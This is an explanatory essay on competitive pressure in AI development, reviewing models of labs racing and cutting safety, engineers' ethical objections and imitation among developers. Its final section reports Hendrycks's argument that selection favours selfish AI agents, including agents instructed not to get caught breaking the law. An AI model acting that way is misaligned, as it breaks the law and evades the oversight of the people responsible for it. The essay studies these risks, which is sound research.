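Whether engineers' ethical objections stop a project depends partly on how many people could do the work. Suppose nine out of ten qualified engineers would refuse a certain task, and each decides independently. An employer who can ask only three people has a 27 percent chance of finding someone willing, but one who can ask twenty has an 88 percent chance. Widespread objections are therefore a much stronger barrier when the skill is rare than when it is common. Strümke and colleagues accept that outstanding professionals can choose among employers and may take ethics into account.

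Replacing someone also takes time. For the loan-screening startup, a fairness check costs $1 million, and a three-month delay in a race lowers the expected payoff by $3 million. If losing the lead engineer would delay the product by three months, agreeing to the check is cheaper than replacing the engineer, provided the check doesn't delay the product as well. A race makes managers less patient with objections, but it also makes losing a key person more expensive. An engineer whose work a colleague can pick up in a week doesn't have this bargaining power.

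AI agents may be reducing the power engineers have when they refuse work, because a colleague who uses agents might take over that work much sooner than before. But replacing the engineer doesn't help the employer if the law requires the check the engineer asked for, because the replacement would have to do it too.

A licence would strengthen employees' position, but it would do less about founders who write their own code. The two founders who built a loan tool in a weekend have no boss to refuse, and the licensing authority would have to find them before it could enforce any rules. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that defining who counts as an AI developer is hard. They also accept that careful development is sometimes a commercial advantage, in which case the developer and the company want the same thing and there is no dilemma.

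### What engineers know and whether they can act on it

Early studies found that engineers had little guidance on ethics. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said that it was useful for their organisation to take ethics into account, but that their AI development practices didn't. They did worry about related practical matters, such as whether they could trace how a system had reached a result, but they had no clear method for dealing with ethics itself.

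One of the six, who worked on medical software, said the team thought less about ethics because regulation was so strict. A product can therefore be safer than its makers' inattention to ethics suggests, if regulation already covers the ethical questions.

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the newest broad review of such studies, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) examine 161 of them, published between 2019 and August 2025. They find that awareness of responsible AI has clearly grown. Before about 2022, many developers didn't see fairness as relevant to their work, and those who tested for it often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. More recent studies describe dedicated staff, regular fairness tests and internal audits. At some companies, good documentation of a model's behaviour now counts towards employees' performance targets.

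The same review shows much less change in priorities. More than 120 of its 161 papers, from the earliest to the latest, report that companies put such work behind other AI development. Lack of training is also a common problem. Some developers applied every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. Teams can therefore run fairness tests without learning whether their product is fair.

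The number of papers reporting a problem doesn't show how many companies have it, and researchers may be more likely to study and report problems than smooth cooperation. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, and only nine of the papers include participants from Asia. Still, the finding about priorities appears in so many separate studies that it is unlikely to come from a few unusual firms. It supports the view that awareness alone doesn't change what a company pays for.

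Knowledge of AI ethics also varies within teams. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people from 43 countries in August and September 2024. Product managers, requirements analysts (who work out what a system must do) and researchers knew more about most ethical principles than software testers and security staff did. People at mid-sized companies and in government reported stronger ethical frameworks than those in smaller or less structured organisations. This is consistent with the idea that young startups have fewer resources to spare for ethics work.

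In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, Europeans were less familiar than North Americans with most principles, except on privacy, data protection and the EU's AI Act. But Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness in studies of Europeans, who often traced it to the GDPR. The two findings are compatible if developers learned from the law mainly about the subjects it covers. The comparison is rough, though, because Baldwin and colleagues recruited largely through an online panel of people in software-related industries who used AI every week, and some of them didn't develop AI.

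Baldwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of software developers by Olson and colleagues, in which a quarter of participants from marginalised groups said they hadn't felt empowered to intervene when ethical issues arose. Developers from these groups also reported ethical concerns more often than others, so some of the people most likely to notice harm feel unable to stop it.

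## Why would rival AI companies cut safety when none of them wants to?

An AI company that refuses to skip safety checks may lose out to a rival that skips them. Its managers may want to test a system properly but still release it early because they expect another company to release first. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of this situation for a small number of leading companies. Their results differ on many points, including whether having more rivals makes the problem worse.

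### A toy model

This toy model is far too simple to describe real companies, but it shows where the pressure to cut safety comes from. N equal labs compete for one prize. Each lab divides its effort between speed and safety, and x is the share it puts into speed. A lab's chance of winning is its x divided by the sum of all labs' x. The winner causes a disaster with probability equal to its x, and collects the prize only if it avoids one.

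Suppose two labs both accept a 10 percent risk of failure. Each wins the race half the time and then succeeds 90 percent of the time, so each can expect 45 percent of the prize. If one lab raises its risk to 20 percent, it wins two thirds of the time and then succeeds 80 percent of the time, so it can expect 53 percent. The other lab can now expect only 30 percent, but it can recover part of the loss by speeding up too.

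The labs settle where none of them gains by changing its share alone. If the others all choose x and one lab chooses y, that lab's expected payoff, as a fraction of the prize, is

y(1 − y) / (y + (N − 1)x)

Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives (1 − 2y)(y + (N − 1)x) = y(1 − y). Since the labs are alike, y equals x in equilibrium. The condition then becomes N(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, so

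x = (N − 1) / (2N − 1)

A lab with no rivals takes almost no risk. Two labs accept a 33 percent chance of disaster, three accept 40 percent and ten accept 47 percent. The chance never exceeds 50 percent, however many labs join, so the first few rivals add most of the risk. Racing also leaves the labs themselves worse off. When two labs race, each expects a third of the prize, though each could expect almost half if both stayed slow.

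The 50 percent ceiling exists only because the winner loses the prize if there is a disaster. If a careless winner kept the prize anyway, every lab would put all its effort into speed. A startup selling a loan-screening tool is closer to that position, because its mistakes mostly hurt the applicants. Some disasters, however, would hurt every lab, whoever caused them. If a disaster costs each lab as much as the prize is worth, the equilibrium falls to 20 percent for two labs and 25 percent for three. The shared danger slows the labs down, but each still has something to gain from being a little faster than the rest.

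### Rivals' number, hostility and information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early model that much of the later work cites. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. When μ is large, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does. Unlike the teams in the toy model, these teams also care who wins if they don't. Their "enmity", e, runs from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

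If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, where n is the number of teams, because it adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five.

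More surprisingly, the risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ equal to 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither knows anything about skill, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

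Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own skill. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. With μ at 5, the same change lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The weakest assumption is that teams choose their precautions once and never respond to each other afterwards. Real companies watch their rivals for years and can slow down when others do. Another assumption is that a single winner takes everything, which may fit a technology that changes the world very suddenly but fits most software poorly.

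### A problem of trust

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes safety as a collective action problem, in which companies face the same kind of dilemma as engineers who would lose too much by refusing alone. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

Whether a company gains by cutting safety depends on the payoffs, as two invented examples show. Suppose two companies earn 4 each if both are careful and 2 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the careless one earns 5. Each company then earns more by being careless, whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose customers distrust a lone careless company, so that it earns 3 instead of 5. Each company then earns more by doing the same as its rival. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful has higher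 expected earnings when 4p is greater than 3p + 2(1 − p), which is true when p is above two thirds.

In this second case, neither company wants to cut safety, but both may do it because they don't trust each other enough. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the others are changes to the four payoffs, such as a smaller reward for exploiting a careful rival or a larger loss when everyone is careless. A fine for carelessness can make both of these changes. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of 3 would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival did.

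Drug companies, like AI companies, profit from being early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive for the companies that cause them. Industries can also police themselves, with mixed results. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties.

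Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the framework depends on at least a moderate advantage to being first. They also expect one-off games like these to be too pessimistic, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against those that cheat. The framework treats care as a yes-or-no choice and includes no estimate of how large the problem is.

Whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma is also disputed. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. They think a race would make war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely, so a state that cares about survival should prefer that nobody races. That makes an agreement possible in principle, but each side would have to believe that the other was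 keeping it.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. The toy model shows the same pattern. Two labs sharing 300 units of effort put a total of 100 into speed, while three labs sharing 300 put in 120.

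The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, the race is so dangerous that even achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Firms still race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win, as Dziuda explains in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

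Suppose two firms are racing to build AGI. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster is worth −300 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. A firm that leaves the race can expect −90, because it still faces the risk of disaster but can't win. If it stays and wins half the time, it can expect −55. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, which would leave each at zero, but neither can bring that about alone.

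Competitive pressure may explain why heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in the same technology. A rule that binds every company would relieve them of a pressure they can't escape by themselves. Asking for regulation doesn't prove that their motives are good, since a company can also want rules that keep newcomers out.

The effects of a policy depend heavily on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk once AGI arrives, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but if the industry is beyond the critical size, it raises the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Mergers can help by reducing the number of competitors, and so can a cautious public project that offers a safer route to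 AGI and encourages private firms to slow down. A firm that can credibly commit to caution may also make its rivals more cautious.

The case for mergers assumes that the industry's resources stay the same however many firms share them. In practice investors supply more money when the prize looks bigger, and a merged company might attract as much as its parts did separately. The model also leaves out what customers lose from weaker competition.

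*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown limit. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors. Adding more makes the players less reckless, presumably because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to risk its survival. Whether a given level of risk can last depends only on the most reckless player. If the model is right, persuading nine companies out of ten to be careful may achieve very little.

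Going from one lab to two is dangerous in all the models, but the effect of a fifth or tenth lab differs between them. They therefore give only weak support to the idea that AI is risky because so many people develop it. The models also assume that every competitor follows the others closely and has a real chance of winning, which is hardly true of thousands of small developers, who may just copy what works.

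### When companies could slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask what makes coordination hard.

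In one model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good, becomes more likely as the more advanced firm moves forward. Each firm keeps going while the percentage gain in its profit from advancing exceeds the risk of disaster. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then also prefer to stop. Even then, the competing firms go at least as far as a monopolist would, and usually further.

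This reasoning can fail if news of a stop travels slowly. A firm that stops alone may lose too much ground before its rival responds, so both may race until disaster. Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even where both firms would stop at once if they were sure of each other. When trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to the end, depending on what each expects the other to do. Better monitoring doesn't always help at that level, because it can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

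Their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms pause and start again. In its model, safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed, and there is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge. "Racing" means going at top speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with safety knowledge.

In the simplest version, the danger is the same at any distance beyond safety. Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profit by about 10 percent, that a year of the rival at full speed lowers it by about 6 percent, and that safety grows at half of top speed. If both firms slow to the safe pace, each gives up only 2 percentage points of growth a year, half of the difference between 10 and 6. A firm that slows down alone gives up 5 points, half of 10. These two numbers determine what can last:

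| Chance of disaster per year beyond the safe pace | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing only |
| Between 2% and 5% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. The low range may be more worrying. When the annual chance of disaster is 1.5 percent, the firms race, and the chance over twenty years reaches 26 percent. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. If they also counted everyone else's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain. Faster progress in safety lowers both limits of the middle range and also makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth.

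Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can develop a stronger model internally for months before rivals learn of it, it can build a lead they can't close. In the middle range, pacing may last only if this hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it. They see information more favourably than Armstrong and colleagues did, because learning that a rival has kept its word makes restraint less risky, whereas learning how strong it is can lead a company to gamble.

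Both papers model only two firms, which have the same top speed. In the later paper, safety improves at a rate the firms can't affect, so they can move faster than safety work but can't cut its budget. The paper also assumes that everyone knows where the safe limit is, which in practice may be the hardest part to agree on.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three labs to estimate how much difference racing could make in practice. The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe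 at any lab would wipe out the value of all three.

| Three labs | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab requires a much larger reduction in danger to delay for a month alone than to delay under a common rule. Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. Under a common rule, a month's delay only postpones profits, which he counts as a loss of 0.25 percent. The labs therefore accept another month whenever it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab that slows down alone removes only a third as much danger, because the other two carry on, so its threshold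 rises to 0.75 points. It also loses ground in the contest for the commercial prize, which adds another 7.5 points. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

Labs cut safety because they compete and because they don't have to count the full danger their own research creates. These two causes multiply each other, so neither has a fixed share of the blame. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count the full danger, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the original gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders, but that average drops to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

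One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down in response, but in Gan's model, if one lab slows slightly, the others can speed up when the prize is small compared with the rest of their business.

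Open publication has a much larger effect. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, each lab's research would advance all of them together, so none could get ahead. Each would then weigh all the danger its work added, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual publication falls well short of this because companies publish late and keep some research private. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

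Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. He finds that it wouldn't slow the race, since each lab would gain as much as before from going faster, but it could make the race safer. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though the labs would respond by putting 75 percent of their computing power into capabilities. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the risk to about 4 percent.

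The precise figures deserve little confidence. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the contest's large role is partly assumed. Labs in the model also earn nothing from customers until the takeoff ends, however good their products are. The model therefore greatly understates what a near-halt in research would cost a company with investors to satisfy.

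The model also doesn't work for every plausible level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, even the strongest competition can't make labs choose the pace the model assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the full-speed probability used in the model. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, since a lab that slows down alone bears the whole commercial cost but removes only part of the danger.

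### Does the first company win?

In all these models, companies benefit from being ahead, but the first company to build something often isn't the one that profits most. Askell and colleagues point out that followers can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the law to become clear. Some business scholars think these advantages usually outweigh those of being first. The Substack writer abundanist goes further, arguing in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that no fortune awaits the first lab to reach AGI.

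If companies believed this, the race would weaken a great deal. Halving the strength of the contest in Gan's model cuts the labs' research share from 50 to 8 percent and the risk from 75 to 49 percent. But companies and investors act on the prize they expect, even if they turn out to be wrong. According to the same essay, SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, estimated its possible market at $28.5 trillion in a share-offering document, with about 80 percent of that in business applications. The essay puts today's entire market for software and IT at $5 to $6 trillion. However, the document is better evidence of a large market for AI than of a large reward for coming first.

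Followers may also catch up within months, which makes any lead worth less. In Gan's model, a six-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to about 44 percent, but that is enough to sustain the race. Close rivals can make the race worse, since a small cut in safety may decide who is in front. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader takes full precautions only if its lead is big enough. If the race has no finish line, which Askell and colleagues think is possible, companies have to keep hurrying just to stay level.

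### Safety work that also adds speed

The models mostly represent safety work as only slowing a lab down, but some safety work improves the product. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and also win customers. Suppose that, in the toy model, effort spent on safety also adds some speed, a fraction k of what the same effort would add if spent directly on speed. With two labs, a k of 0.2 cuts the equilibrium risk from 33 to 17 percent, and a k of one third eliminates it. With ten labs, eliminating the risk requires a k of about 0.47.

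So a fairly modest overlap can end the race in the toy model, and this seems a more serious objection than doubts about the prize. But the objection applies only to work that overlaps, and checks that mainly protect outsiders, such as a fairness test for a loan tool, often don't overlap.

Better safety methods can also encourage companies to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept their pace. But they speed up, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction and leaves the risk at 66 percent.

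### Talk of a race can start one

A company's choice in a trust problem depends on what it expects of others, so talk about a race can change behaviour even if nobody was racing before. With the payoffs used earlier, a company that thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to be careful will be careful itself. If speeches and headlines lower that estimate to 60 percent, it will cut safety, and the rival will then have good reason to do the same.

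Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat the story of an AI race as a danger in addition to any actual race. They accept that the story is partly true, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and countries such as China had announced that they wanted to lead. More recently, contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection warned that the idea of an AI arms race can become self-fulfilling and narrow the choices governments think they have, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

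Some people also gain from promoting the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes large technology companies promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the danger of a Chinese victory as a main argument in an essay against AI safety regulation. If such arguments succeed, they can block the common rule that would let companies slow down together, and each company will then be right to expect its rivals to hurry.

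## What changes when there are thousands of developers instead of a few?

Having thousands of developers makes it more likely that at least one does something harmful. It also lets habits spread as firms imitate one another, even though most developers aren't racing each other.

The average level of care among AI developers doesn't by itself determine whether one of them will cause a disaster, though people who worry about careless AI often confuse the two. One developer can cause a disaster even if almost all the others are careful. A field that is careless on average may also never have a disaster, if none of its products can do much damage.

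### The chance that at least one developer does harm

Suppose each of N developers has the same probability p of releasing something seriously harmful in a given year, and what one does has no bearing on what the others do. The chance that none of them does harm is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 20,000 developers and a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the combined chance is about 86 percent, even though the typical developer is extremely safe. For five such developers, it would be only 0.05 percent. To bring the chance for 20,000 down to 5 percent, each developer's probability would have to fall to about 1 in 390,000.

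Whether the least careful developer matters more than the average one depends on how much damage one developer can do. A careless loan-screening tool harms the people who apply to the banks that use it, so the total harm depends mainly on how many such tools there are. If a system could help someone make a biological weapon, a single release might be enough for a catastrophe, even if every other developer behaved well.

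Developers aren't all alike, and for a given average risk, differences between them raise the chance that at least one causes harm. If two of the 20,000 were certain to cause harm and the rest never did, the average would still be 1 in 10,000, but the chance of harm would be 100 percent, and ethics courses for the other 19,998 would not lower it.

Links between developers can greatly lower the chance of any harm. If all 20,000 built on the same model, and their only risk was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw that made every product harmful, the chance of any harm would be 1 in 10,000. But the flaw would produce 20,000 harmful products at once, so the expected number of harmful products would still be two. Real developers share some models, tools and laws, and an accident at one firm may frighten others into taking more care, so the 86 percent is only a rough guide.

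### The unilateralist's curse

Careful people with good intentions can still cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm, but they judge this separately and make random errors, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, and it took only one landowner who thought a few "could do little harm" to introduce them.

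In their model, each member's estimate is the true value plus an error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single member has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one member makes this mistake is about 50 percent in a group of four and 97 percent in a group of twenty. The step might be publishing the weights of a model that could help both doctors and terrorists. Nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them.

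Replacing investors with charities wouldn't remove this problem, which arises in the model even though nobody is trying to make money. Profit can make it worse, since a developer who gains from a release may go ahead even if they expect it to do slightly more harm than good.

Members can correct for the curse by requiring stronger evidence before they act. If true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four members should act only when their estimate is above 1. In the example, this cuts the chance of a mistake from 50 to 9 percent. A majority vote does even better, lowering the chance among five members from 58 to 3 percent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse applies only to people who act alone without correcting for it.

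Both remedies are harder with thousands of developers. To set the right threshold, a developer has to know roughly how many others could take the same step, and a vote binds only those who accept the result. American microbiologists did pause research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until they had agreed on safety guidelines, but they belonged to one profession in one country.

By the same arithmetic, an agreement that needs everyone's support is less likely to hold when there are more developers. If each developer is 99 percent likely to keep a promise to pause, and they decide independently, the probability that all of them keep it is about 95 percent for five developers and 0.004 percent for a thousand.

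Some people doubt that acting alone is usually bad, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most others with access to them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues respond that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. They also accept that the curse may have been useful in the past, when people deferred too much to authority.

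The model also assumes that developers' errors are independent. If every developer relies on the same misleading safety test, they will all make the same mistake, and adding more developers changes little. The curse is strongest where many developers judge the same risky step with different information and can't discuss it.

### How unsafe practice spreads by imitation

The typical developer's behaviour depends partly on whom it copies. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people imitate those who do well. Developers in a population of 100 meet in pairs and race for a large prize. Some always follow safety precautions. Others never do, which saves money and makes them faster. A third type starts out safe and then copies its rival's choice from the previous round.

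Ignoring precautions carries a risk of a setback that wipes out the developer's earnings. In one of their examples, the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it, and an unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast. With a 60 percent risk of a setback, the average payoffs per round are roughly these, leaving out the much smaller income from products sold along the way:

| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
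|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that developers only have to notice who is doing well, rather than work out the best strategy.

From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The probability of copying is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in payoff))

where the difference is the other developer's payoff minus its own, and β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. If β is 5 and an unsafe developer earns 0.2 more than a safe one, the exponent is −1 and the safe developer copies with a probability of 73 percent. In the reverse comparison, the unsafe developer copies the safe one with a probability of 27 percent. Some developers therefore move towards safety by chance, but more move away from it. If β is zero, payoffs don't matter and every comparison is a coin toss.

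The outcome of a short race depends on the risk of a setback and on how much speed a developer gains by being unsafe. With the speeds in the example, Han and colleagues find three ranges:

| Risk of a setback | What spreads | What earns developers more as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe conduct | Unsafe conduct |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe conduct | Safe conduct |
| Above 78% | Safe conduct | Safe conduct |

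At the lower limit, two unsafe developers earn as much as two safe ones. At the upper limit, both strategies earn the same in a population split evenly between them. If an unsafe developer is s times as fast as a safe one, the limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). The three ranges stay the same if a setback also hits the safe rival.

Han and colleagues see a need only in the middle range for rules that make developers safer. But they measure social welfare by the developers' own payoffs, which leaves out everyone else. At a 20 percent risk of a setback, two unsafe developers earn about 60 each per round, and two safe ones earn 50 each. If each unsafe developer also does more than 10 in damage to outsiders per round, society loses from conduct that counts as beneficial in the model. For products like the loan-screening tool, the harmful range could extend well below 33 percent.

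Adding competitors to a race makes safety harder to sustain. With five teams, unsafe conduct spreads at risks of up to 94 percent, compared with 78 percent with fewer teams, and this limit approaches 100 percent as the number of teams grows. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins and attracts imitators, so a single reckless developer can change what the typical developer does.

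But this result applies only to teams chasing the same prize. Thousands of developers sell ordinary software in separate markets. Their situation is closer to the long races in the same paper, where the prize is so distant that income from each round matters more. In those races, safe developers and those that copy their rival's last move usually take over, unless setbacks and detection are both unlikely. If customers catch a developer ignoring precautions, it earns nothing in that round, and a rival has time to retaliate. This is some reason to expect small software firms to behave better than companies in a short race, provided somebody checks their products.

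### When some developers have more influence

In the basic model, any developer can meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, place developers in a network where each competes with its neighbours and copies only them. Arranging the developers in a grid, with four neighbours each, changes almost nothing. Unsafe conduct becomes much less common in short races when a few developers, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest.

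A likely reason is that a hub's earnings change when its neighbours copy it. With the payoffs above, an unsafe hub earns 60 from each safe neighbour at first, but only 30 once they have copied it. A safe hub whose neighbours have copied it earns 50 from each. A hub earns from every connection, so these differences add up, and its neighbours have a strong reason to copy whatever works. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the advantage of unequal networks almost disappeared.

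The researchers also fixed some developers' behaviour so that they always acted safely. In long races, fixing only the best-connected developer out of 1,000 made the whole population safe in most simulations. In short races, it took more of these well-connected developers, or hubs, and some unsafe conduct remained. Hubs can also spread unsafe conduct. When their behaviour was not fixed, hubs in long races preferred unsafe development even where developers as a group would have earned more by being safe.

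These are simulations of invented networks, and nobody knows how closely the AI industry resembles them. But they count against the assumption that having more developers must make good conduct harder to achieve. A regulator might improve conduct across much of the industry by changing how a few firms behave, if others imitate them.

### Does selection favour selfish AI systems?

Selection can also act on AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help their design spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to favour selfishness.

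AI systems meet the same conditions for selection that apply to firms. Companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy or buy more of those that work well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the same argument and ties it to the number of developers, because many developers make many different systems for competition to select from.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will adopt it. Making some AI systems safe wouldn't be enough, because less scrupulous ones would outcompete them.

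How far this goes depends on numbers missing from the argument. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general description of evolution, splits the change in a trait's average into the effect of some agents being copied more than others and the effect of changes made during copying. Suppose half of all agents are ruthless, and in each generation a ruthless agent leaves 1.1 copies for every one that a scrupulous agent leaves. The ruthless share rises from 50 to 72 percent in ten generations. If developers find and correct one in twenty of the ruthless copies in each generation, the share instead falls and settles at 45 percent. If they correct more than one in eleven, ruthless agents eventually disappear.

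One reply is that selection is weak. If ruthlessness brings only 1 percent more copies instead of 10, its share rises from 50 to just 52 percent after ten generations, and luck could easily hide the difference. Human behaviour in a simplified AI race also looks noisy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) fitted an evolutionary model to people's choices in a laboratory game. The best fit had more random changes of strategy than their reference case and a much lower strength of selection, β, at 0.01 instead of 2. With a β of 2, a payoff advantage of 0.5 gives a 73 percent chance of copying. With a β of 0.01, the same chance requires an advantage of 100. People playing a short game may respond to payoffs differently from companies that can go bankrupt.

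Hendrycks argues that speed could make up for weak selection. AI systems might one day pass through many generations in minutes, and a 1 percent advantage over a hundred generations has about the same effect as a 10 percent advantage over ten.

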